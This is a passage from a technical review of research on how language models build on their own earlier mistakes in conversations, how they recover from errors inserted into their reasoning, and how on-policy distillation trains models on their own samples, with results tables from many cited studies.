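A mistake can also spoil later answers without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated the two with a ledger task, run at temperature 0 on Qwen3-8B without thinking. Each of 400 messages contains a record with a short code and two numbers. The model replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals and the sum of the numbers, or reports a duplicate if the code has appeared before. Serval scored three abilities separately over 20 runs:

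- **Recognizing duplicates** got worse. The error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.
- **Processing the current record** stayed roughly stable, with an error rate of 0.4% to 0.5%.
- **Keeping count** never failed in 8,000 steps.

Much of the rise in recognition errors came from false alarms, where the model reported a new code as a duplicate. These rose from one in the first half of the runs to 39 in the second. The model also missed many codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier. It did not get worse at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, so the task seems to have become harder as the codes accumulated.

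When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the recognition error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Self-conditioning therefore cannot explain the whole rise, although five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

Serval also planted a wrong count, adding 10 to the model's own figure around step 100. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure the model made no new mistakes, because it incremented correctly each time even though every later count was wrong. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

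Text without mistakes could also make the count fail. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter follow-up of 200 steps, it failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone. It failed in 19 when the messages also contained a neutral sentence, and in none when an equally long reminder of the exact count replaced that sentence.

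A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which an error occurred, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later lost it again. The model tended to continue from whatever number was in its recent replies. The reminders also came from a program that always had the right count, and a deployed system may not have such a program.

### Why thinking helped

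Qwen3 models can write a chain of thought before answering, a mode their developers trained with reinforcement learning. In this mode, they did not self-condition in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations of the context. Alternatively, the effect may arise because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which makes the model process each turn more independently.

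They tested a related idea on Gemma3 12B, which had no such training, by keeping only the most recent turns in its context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. Showing a model less of its history can therefore help without reinforcement learning, at least in a task where the model needs only the last total. Some of the gain may come from the shorter context, but *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that isolating the steps from one another mattered more than shortening the context.

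The trimming test does not show why Qwen3 improved. It removed old answers, whereas Qwen3's software removes only old reasoning and leaves the wrong answers in place. Models that answer without reasoning have no old reasoning in their histories and still self-conditioned, so removing it cannot be enough to prevent self-conditioning. The training alone cannot be enough either, because the Qwen3 models self-conditioned when thinking was off.

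Qwen3 most likely avoids self-conditioning because it writes new reasoning at each turn. Sinha and colleagues found that this reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, but they did not establish whether the models added up all the numbers again or reused the last total without stating it. Reasoning is not always enough, since Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned. However, in that test the earlier reasoning stayed in the context and contained planted mistakes, so the Gemma3 models differed from Qwen3 in both their training and the history they were given.

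Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Pigeonholing* that reinforcement learning is not a sufficient cause. They showed models a conversation in which the assistant had given the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question one or more times, then asked the question again. In three small models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

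The models also became more certain. With ten planted answers, the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choice among four options fell from 1.16 to 0.48 bits, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.86 to zero. Repeated mistakes can lower entropy while making the answers worse, so an entropy test may miss self-conditioning.

Nam and colleagues then trained the three small models with RLVR on social reasoning questions. With three wrong answers in the context, ordinary RLVR raised average accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points, while RLVR with mistakes planted in the training prompts raised it by 19 to 47 points. Ordinary RLVR therefore taught these models little about ignoring mistakes they had not seen in training. Even RLVR with planted mistakes did not reliably help models correct their own repeated attempts. These models did not produce long reasoning as Qwen3 does, so the experiment does not rule out that reinforcement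 learning could help by improving reasoning.

### Wrong drafts in reasoning models

Past mistakes still mislead reasoning models in some settings. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check each one first. On 132 difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 57.6% with no wrong solutions to 34.2% with one and 23.3% with two. Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-5's fell by at most about 6 percentage points on four sets of competition problems.

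Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, their new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it. The drafts came from a few strong open models, so most of the models tested were given another model's mistakes. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, while majority voting over independent attempts improved.

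This result probably differs from Sinha and colleagues' because their models could ignore the mistakes more easily. In the running-total task, the user's messages contain everything needed to compute the right answer, and nothing directs the model's attention to its old totals. Cheng and colleagues made their models read a plausible but wrong argument about the same problem. Thinking seems to protect a model from past mistakes when it can start afresh, but less so when it has to work through them.

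### Getting lost in conversation

A model has many chances to build on its own mistakes in ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

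Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled.

Lowering the temperature narrowed the gap much less in conversations than in single messages. For GPT-4o, going from temperature 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the instruction came in one message. When the instruction came in pieces, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. Part of the remaining gap came from the simulated user, which still sampled at temperature 1, but setting both the user and the assistant to 0 still left a gap of about 30 points. In practice, models are not perfectly deterministic at temperature 0, and Laban and colleagues point out that one different token in an early turn can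 change the rest of the conversation.

In another test, the conversation ended with a message that repeated every piece of information given earlier. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this reminder, 59.1% without it, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by 14 points even when the last message contained all the information. That conversation included GPT-4o's own premature answers, but it also made the context longer, so either may have contributed to the drop.

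In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a model's earlier replies on its final answer. They took finished conversations with five models, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again at temperature 0. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set of conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 points when the word was repeated to match the original length, so the shorter context did not explain the gain.

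The average effect is small, but it varies widely between conversations. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had clearly hurt the result. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of these improvements may be luck, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and made about six attempts at each. Earlier replies can also be useful. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, removing the assistant's replies reduced drift in one type of task, but in another they helped the model remember easily overlooked requirements.

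A model's own earlier replies therefore seem to account for only part of the loss in conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to a mismatch with the user's intent, which the model has to keep inferring over the conversation. Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team measured a 33% drop in models from GPT-5 onward, compared with 39% in earlier models.

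Training on conversations helps more. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning on the model's own conversations and rewarded it for holding back when information was missing. Before training, the model kept 62.6% of its single-message performance in conversations; afterwards it kept 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to postpone its answer and then respond as it would have if given everything in one message. This raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Both methods discourage premature answers, so part of the gain probably comes from putting fewer mistakes into the context rather than handling them better.

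## Recovery from errors placed in a model's reasoning

A model that makes a mistake partway through a chain of thought can still correct it before answering. To measure how often this happens, experimenters interrupt the model's reasoning, change a step to introduce an error, let the model continue and check its final answer. Because every model is given an error, the test mostly separates how well a model recovers from how well it keeps sampling noise from causing errors in the first place.

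Recovery scores need a baseline because models also get some problems wrong when their reasoning hasn't been altered. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compares accuracy with and without an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning. Other researchers test only problems the model has already solved, so a wrong answer probably comes from the alteration.

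### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's own reasoning at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, and applied seven interventions at each point. The model then wrote eight continuations of every altered chain, about 2.9 million in total.

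The last column of the table gives the median change in reasoning length across the nine models, not counting the inserted text.

| Intervention | What changes | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Another model adds a valid next step | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewords the whole chain so far | −37% |
| Random characters | Noise makes up a third of the last step | +18% |
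| Wikipedia text | An unrelated paragraph replaces the last step | +158% |
| Wrong step | Another model adds a plausible but false step | +16% |
| False fact | Another model adds an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | The opening of a chain on another topic replaces the last step | +35% |

The main measure, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. It was close to 100% for most combinations of model and intervention, and the pattern was similar in all three subjects. Earlier interventions did more harm. Larger models were generally more robust. At the 30% point, the smallest model scored 65%, an 8-billion-parameter model 94% and QwQ-32B 99%.

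Majority robustness can be high even when many single continuations fail. If a model answered correctly in 90% of its continuations of every problem, its majority robustness would be 99.5%. But accuracy over single continuations was also high. After one wrong step in a logic problem, eight of the models were right 94% to 99.8% of the time, and the smallest was right 63% of the time. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B still scored 99%, while the smallest model fell to 46%.

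Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 97% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model scored 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's, barely more than on its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had written the text before the error. The smallest model may also have solved some of the problems by luck the first time, so some of its failures may not be due to the interventions.

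### Doubt, style and length

The models often reacted to an intervention with a phrase such as "Wait, no" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues counted these reactions by having a language model classify whether each of the next 20 sentences pointed to an error or irrelevant material in the earlier reasoning. In reasoning without an intervention, 15.3% of sentences did this. The share jumped right after most interventions, especially the irrelevant and false ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in continuations that ended with the right answer.

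This correlation does not establish that doubt causes recovery, so the researchers also added the word "Wait" after each intervention in the logic problems. At the 10% point, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points after unrelated reasoning, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step and 1.1 after a false fact. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement. The doubt phrase therefore most clearly helped models return to the question after unrelated reasoning.

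*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned models seldom corrected their own errors. Inserting expressions of uncertainty measurably steered them away from wrong paths, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the experimenters had located the error. Inserted uncertainty can prompt a model to reconsider, but the model must still be able to work out the right step.

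Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, although it was meant to preserve the content. It also removed most signs of doubt. In the paraphrased runs, these appeared in only 6.8% of sentences before the model resumed and 7.6% afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that rewording removes the hesitations, and that the model then continues in the same confident style and checks its reasoning less.

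Paraphrasing may also have done harm because it changed the whole chain up to that point, while the other interventions changed only the last step. Some of the harm may also come from lost content, since GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals and classified 2% to 8% as not equivalent.

Recovery could also involve much longer reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning more than 200% longer on average at every position. Two models account for much of this average, with increases of 665% and 625%. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about 400% more even after a correct step, so dealing with errors cannot explain most of its extra length. In the other eight models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer. Longer reasoning takes more compute to generate and has more places where sampling noise can introduce another error.

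### Tests that find much less recovery

Other experiments gave less favourable results. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. The solutions came from the GSM8K dataset, not from the models. They tested each type of alteration to the steps on 100 problems.

A wrong result in one equation lowered the accuracy of Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. On average, the wrong result lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 3 for a false claim attributed to the problem's author, 2 for missing steps and 0.4 for redundant ones.

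Changing the units lowered the score by 9 points, but that figure is hard to interpret. In one example, a model was marked wrong for answering 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, although the two are equal.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a number, an operator or a key phrase, and the original model continued at a temperature of 0.2. In a second version, all the models continued the same altered openings, which another model had written. The table gives the share of right answers on GSM8K:

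| Model | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were not trained for long reasoning but still recovered in about two fifths of cases, and some of their corrections began with phrases like "Wait a minute". Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning amplifies an ability that strong models already have. But all seven models had been through some post-training, so the experiment does not show that base models have this ability.

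The type of model explains part of the gap between these results and those of von Recum and colleagues, who tested only reasoning models. R1 kept about 93% of its accuracy, close to their figures. Several features of the tasks probably matter too:

- **Room to recover.** GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so 100 tokens can cover much of the work, and the altered number often feeds directly into the answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and calculate the same quantity more than once.
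- **What remains in the text.** Von Recum and colleagues usually added a wrong step after correct ones, which the model could still consult. Changing the result of an existing equation removes the right value, so the model has to work it out again.
- **Who wrote the earlier text.** QwQ recovered far less often from another model's opening than from its own. Silver and colleagues found that it did not always resume its usual self-checking style after unfamiliar text, which fits the harm from paraphrasing.
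- **How the task presents the solution.** A model told to complete a partial solution may treat the existing steps as given.

A model can reach the right answer without detecting or correcting the error if the altered step has little effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore sorts continuations by whether they carry the error forward, correct it, or reach the right answer without using the altered step. Models corrected the error in only 27% of continuations.

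### Does post-training improve recovery?

None of these comparisons isolates post-training, since the models also differ in size, data and developer. Li and Goyal (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They interrupted a model's reasoning with a fifth of a full chain of thought that the same model had written about a different question. Von Recum and colleagues used only a single sentence of unrelated reasoning.

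With errors placed in their reasoning, 15 reasoning models averaged 74.9% accuracy on mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts. Recovery had little to do with ordinary ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. AM-Thinking-32B was trained with reinforcement learning and Qwen3-1.7B by distillation, so reinforcement learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery on this test.

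Interruptions at the start did the most harm. Models usually begin by restating the question, and leaving that first paragraph in place raised average recovery above 83.5% in all but two models. A model seems to recover more easily when its reasoning already states the task.

Li and Goyal then fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on solutions by AM-Thinking-32B. Although these solutions were all correct, the fine-tuned models recovered poorly from errors, like their teacher. After further fine-tuning stopped helping, reinforcement learning from the same checkpoints improved recovery by 15.3% to 28.9% and ordinary accuracy by 5.4% to 7.6%.

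This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can improve recovery itself, because the experimenters introduced the disturbance themselves and recovery improved far more than general accuracy. But they chose students that were unusually bad at recovering, which left more room for improvement. Returning to the question after a digression may also be easier than finding a false step in an otherwise relevant argument.

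Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tested false steps directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with the GRPO algorithm, either on ordinary problems or on a mixture in which some solutions began with an error written by GPT-4o-mini. Each test had 100 problems:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
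|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
| Mixture with flawed steps | 41% | 24% |

The drop from 20% to 19% is a difference of one problem, though Amjith and colleagues present it as a sign that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more vulnerable to errors. Each score on the flawed problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so even the mixture's 5-point advantage could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions.

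The training was also brief, with 150 updates and two attempts per problem. The experiment does not establish whether ordinary reinforcement learning helps or harms recovery. Nam and colleagues tested models with repeated wrong answers in conversations and likewise found that training with planted mistakes helped much more than ordinary RLVR.

### Inserted errors and sampled errors

Inserted errors may be easier for models to notice than their own. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested sometimes wrote "Wait" even after a correct inserted step, apparently because another model had written the step. Silver and colleagues note that their alterations were probably unlike the models' own mistakes, which may have made recovery artificially easy. They suggest using wrong continuations that the model itself gives a high probability.

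A model's own errors also tend to occur where it is weakest. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% on half of all sums and 39% on the other half. If an experimenter plants an error in a random sum and the model recalculates it, the recalculation is wrong 20% of the time. If the model made the error itself, the sum is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the recalculation is wrong 38% of the time.

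Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared inserted errors with errors made by a model. They fine-tuned small models on solutions to four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku problems. Some of these solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models solutions that stopped after an error, which was either another inserted one or one made by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

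| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Model-made errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The wording of the errors cannot explain the gap in multiplication. For at least 95% of the model-made errors, the program that inserted errors produced the same wrong step within 10,000 tries. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context, since models make particular errors at particular places. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct one of its own multiplication errors, it repeated the error in a quarter of cases. These models had learned to spot inserted errors, so the gap may be smaller in models without that training.

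A model does not always treat an inserted error as foreign text. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model did not correct the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was planted in the model's own turn, but did when it came from the user. Whether a model corrects an error can therefore depend as much on where the error appears in the conversation as on its content.

Whether an error made during sampling resembles an inserted one depends on its cause. Some errors are the model's most probable output and would occur even with greedy decoding, like many in the running-total task that causes self-conditioning across turns. Others are unlucky draws of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A model that reconsiders an unlucky draw will probably choose correctly the second time, so in this respect the draw resembles an inserted error.

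An unlucky draw is usually harder to notice than an inserted paragraph about history. The most similar inserted error is a single changed digit or operator, and models without long reasoning often failed to recover from those. Most of these tests also generated the continuation at low or moderate temperatures, where new unlucky draws are rare, so they provide little evidence of how well a model recovers at temperatures where such draws keep occurring.

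### Forcing unlikely tokens

No published experiment appears to have forced the same improbable and harmful tokens on a base model, its supervised fine-tuned version and its version after reinforcement learning, then compared how often each recovers. Such an experiment would directly test how post-training affects recovery.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) forced only the first token of each answer. Replacing the most probable first token with the twentieth most probable reduced the Gemma 4 31B base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.0% to 55.3%. The instruction-tuned version stayed at 96.6%, although it gave the twentieth token a probability of only about 3 in 10 million.

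This suggests that post-training can make a model much more tolerant of unusual openings and make such openings far rarer. But the forced tokens were mostly harmless words such as "First" or "To", and the two versions did not necessarily receive the same ones. The comparison also does not separate the effects of different stages of Gemma's post-training. Not every post-trained model was as tolerant, and Qwen3.6-27B fell from 96.4% to 90.1% in the same test.

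Two other experiments compare a base model with its version after reinforcement learning, but they insert helpful tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had both models read the same text and substituted the trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's, which affected about 4% of tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens of an answer. Forcing the base model to start with the opening that reinforcement learning favours recovered most of the gain in accuracy. Much of the benefit in that case came from choosing a better start, which a model can learn to do without getting better at repairing a bad start.

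## Training a model on its own samples

Teacher forcing gives a model little practice in continuing from its own mistakes, and on-policy training provides that practice. If a student makes an arithmetic slip in 20% of its solutions and its teacher in 1%, then 10,000 of the student's solutions contain about 2,000 slips, and 10,000 of the teacher's contain about 100. The student's samples also contain the kinds of errors it makes itself, which inserted errors may not match. Models that Wu and colleagues trained on inserted errors often failed to notice errors that a model had made itself.

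Because the model trains on its own samples, the training text changes as the model does. As one kind of mistake becomes rare, it takes up less of the training, and the remaining kinds take up more. This helps only if the feedback is still correct after a mistake.

### Teacher prefixes and student prefixes

In distillation, the two kinds of training minimize these losses:

off-policy loss = average over prefixes written by the **teacher** of D(teacher ‖ student)

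on-policy loss = average over prefixes written by the **student** of D(teacher ‖ student)

Training a model on its own samples changes only the source of the prefixes, which the model now generates itself. The DAgger bound gives a theoretical reason for this change, since it depends on the learner's error rate in states that the learner itself reaches.

Most current systems train on the student's prefixes and also switch the divergence to D(student ‖ teacher). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, give two reasons for using this divergence: it can be estimated from the student's samples, and it penalizes continuations that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. Comparisons of off-policy and on-policy distillation therefore often test both changes at once.

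### From scheduled sampling to SCoRe

Training a model on its own samples predates large language models. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed scheduled sampling, which randomly chooses at each position whether the model reads the real previous token or one it has just predicted. Predicted tokens become more common as training goes on. The target is still the next token of the real text, which can be a bad continuation of a predicted token. If the text reads "a cup of hot tea" and the model predicts "tea" after "a cup of", the next target is "tea" again, so the model learns to write "a cup of tea tea".

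Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) removed the fixed targets in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They first trained their model with ordinary log loss, then had it write a growing final part of each text itself. They used reinforcement learning, with the finished text's score on a measure such as BLEU as the reward. This reward can be computed for whatever the model writes, but it is only a single number for the whole text.

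*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced generalized knowledge distillation, in which a teacher model provides a target at every position of the student's text. Developers can choose how much of the training text the student generates and which divergence to use.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method for training a model to correct its own answers without a teacher. The model answers a problem, is asked to look for mistakes, and answers again. A model trained this way might learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so the first stage of training rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage trains both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a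 penalty for the reverse.

On the MATH test, a second attempt lowered the original Gemini 1.5 Flash model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After SCoRe training, a second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of a second attempt improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, doing so on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. As a share of wrong first answers, corrections rose from about 10% to about 15%.

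### Feedback on a faulty solution

A problem asks how many eggs are left if seven boxes hold eight eggs each and six eggs break. The student writes "7 × 8 = 54. 54 − 6 = 48", but the right answer is 50. In the form of on-policy distillation that *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* describes, the feedback on each token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. With invented probabilities, and some tokens grouped together, the feedback might look like this:

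| Student's text | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 54 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| 54 − 6 = | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and reaches a final answer of 48, an automatic check of that answer can detect only that 48 is wrong. When two of eight attempts succeed, the original form of GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt the same advantage, −0.58. The update therefore makes both the correct "7 × 8 =" and the incorrect "54" less likely, and training can distinguish them only by averaging over many rollouts.

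The teacher's feedback puts most of the penalty on "54", which teaches the student to write it less often (noise suppression). In the next row, which concerns recovery, the teacher gives a probability of only 0.45 to carrying on after "54", and it might give 0.40 to "Wait". Feedback on the sampled tokens alone teaches the student to carry on less often, while a loss that compares the full distributions also teaches it to write "Wait". An off-policy student would get almost no training at this position, because the teacher would hardly ever write "7 × 8 = 54".

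A teacher's feedback does not depend on whether the final answer is correct, so distillation can make a wrong solution more likely if the teacher gives it more probability than the student does. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* proposes discarding such rollouts, along with correct ones that the teacher finds less probable than the student does. On seven mathematics tests, this filter raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student from 40.7% to 45.9% and that of an 8-billion-parameter student from 44.3% to 49.4%. It required no extra rollouts, but it used information about correctness that plain distillation lacks.

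### Compressed models that fall into loops

Some of the clearest evidence for on-policy distillation comes from models with heavily compressed weights. Chen and colleagues compressed four small models from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.79 or 1.88. They first tried to recover the lost performance with off-policy distillation from the uncompressed model. In the Qwen3 models, this restored scores on short multiple-choice tests to 86% of their original level, but scores on MATH-500 to only 27%. The losses were larger on tests with longer answers, although those tests are also harder.

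The compressed models often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Chen and colleagues measured this repetition in Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits, using greedy decoding on 200 MATH-500 problems, but the accuracy figures are for the whole test.

| | Original | After off-policy distillation | After on-policy distillation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a repeated phrase | 12% | 70% | 17% |
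| Ran to the length limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Right answer | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The decoding was greedy, so unlucky draws did not cause these loops. Compression shifts every prediction slightly, which changes the prefixes that follow. The result shows that on-policy training can keep a model from looping despite imperfect predictions, but the experiment did not test tolerance of random draws.

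Chen and colleagues also checked whether more off-policy training would have worked as well. Both methods continued from the same checkpoints with the same prompts, number of updates and learning rate. On-policy training won all 16 comparisons of model, precision and test. The scores on MATH-500 were:

| Model and precision | Start | More off-policy training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
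| Qwen3-0.6B, 2.79 bits | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.88 bits | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.79 bits | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.88 bits | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

Doubling or tripling the length of the off-policy mathematics phase brought almost no further gain. But the on-policy models were also rewarded for correct answers and trained with the reversed divergence, so the prefixes were not the only difference. The two methods also shared a learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

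### Teachers on unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation moves part of the mismatch from the student to the teacher, which must predict the next token after text it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the teacher's problem reversed exposure bias, and the student's and teacher's problems together dual exposure bias.

Part of their evidence that the teacher is faulty is that it gives the tokens in student-written text less probability than the student does. This is weak evidence, because any model gives its own samples a higher log probability on average than a different model does (KL divergence is never negative). They also found that the teacher's predictions after student text and after its own text moved further apart as the texts got longer. This doesn't show that the teacher's predictions are wrong either, because texts that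 have diverged should lead to different predictions.

*Meet Students Where They Are* provides a more direct test. It gives a teacher the first part of a student's solution and measures how often the teacher then reaches the right answer. It also tries a remedy, which is to train the teacher on such prefixes before distillation, using RLVR with a reward for a right final answer. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

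| Teacher | No prefix | First 50% of student's solution | First 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 61.0% | 28.9% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, adapted | 54.4% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 46.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adapted | 49.1% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

The student paired with Qwen3-4B solves 12.5% of these problems. It would average the same if it continued from its own prefixes, because the result would be an ordinary sample. The original teacher therefore leads the student by 48 points when it starts a problem from scratch, but by only 10 when it continues from the first 90% of the student's solution.

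The adapted Qwen3-4B recovered far more often from the student's prefixes, although it became worse at solving problems from the start. General improvement in mathematics cannot explain this gain, so reinforcement learning on another model's unfinished solutions seems to have trained recovery itself. However, some of the prefixes contained no error, and some of the original drop may come from the length of the prefix or the difficulty of finishing from it. The experiment did not include equally long prefixes written by the teacher, which would have separated these causes.

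Students also learned more from the adapted teachers. Qwen3-4B's student averaged 35.3% when distilled from the adapted version and 31.5% when distilled from the original. With a teacher that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems, the student averaged 32.0%, so most of that gain came from training on the student's prefixes. In the second pairing in the table, the student scored 33.2% with the adapted teacher, 30.2% with the original and 32.4% with the teacher trained on whole problems. Each figure comes from a single training run.

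Wang, Yan and colleagues change the prefixes instead of the teacher. Their method, MOTAB, lets the student write a solution step by step while the teacher scores the probability of each step:

1. The teacher accepts a step if its probability is above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is itself uncertain.
2. When a step falls below the threshold, the method looks back for the sharpest earlier drop in probability and returns to the point just before it.
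3. The teacher continues from that point.
4. The training text joins the student's faulty attempt to the teacher's continuation with a word such as "However".

The student then learns from the joined text by supervised fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, MOTAB scored 33.8% on the AIME 2024 competition and 79.0% on MATH-500. A form of on-policy distillation scored 32.9% and 79.2%, so correcting the teacher's side of the mismatch gave no clear advantage in this test.

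### Replaying the teacher's history

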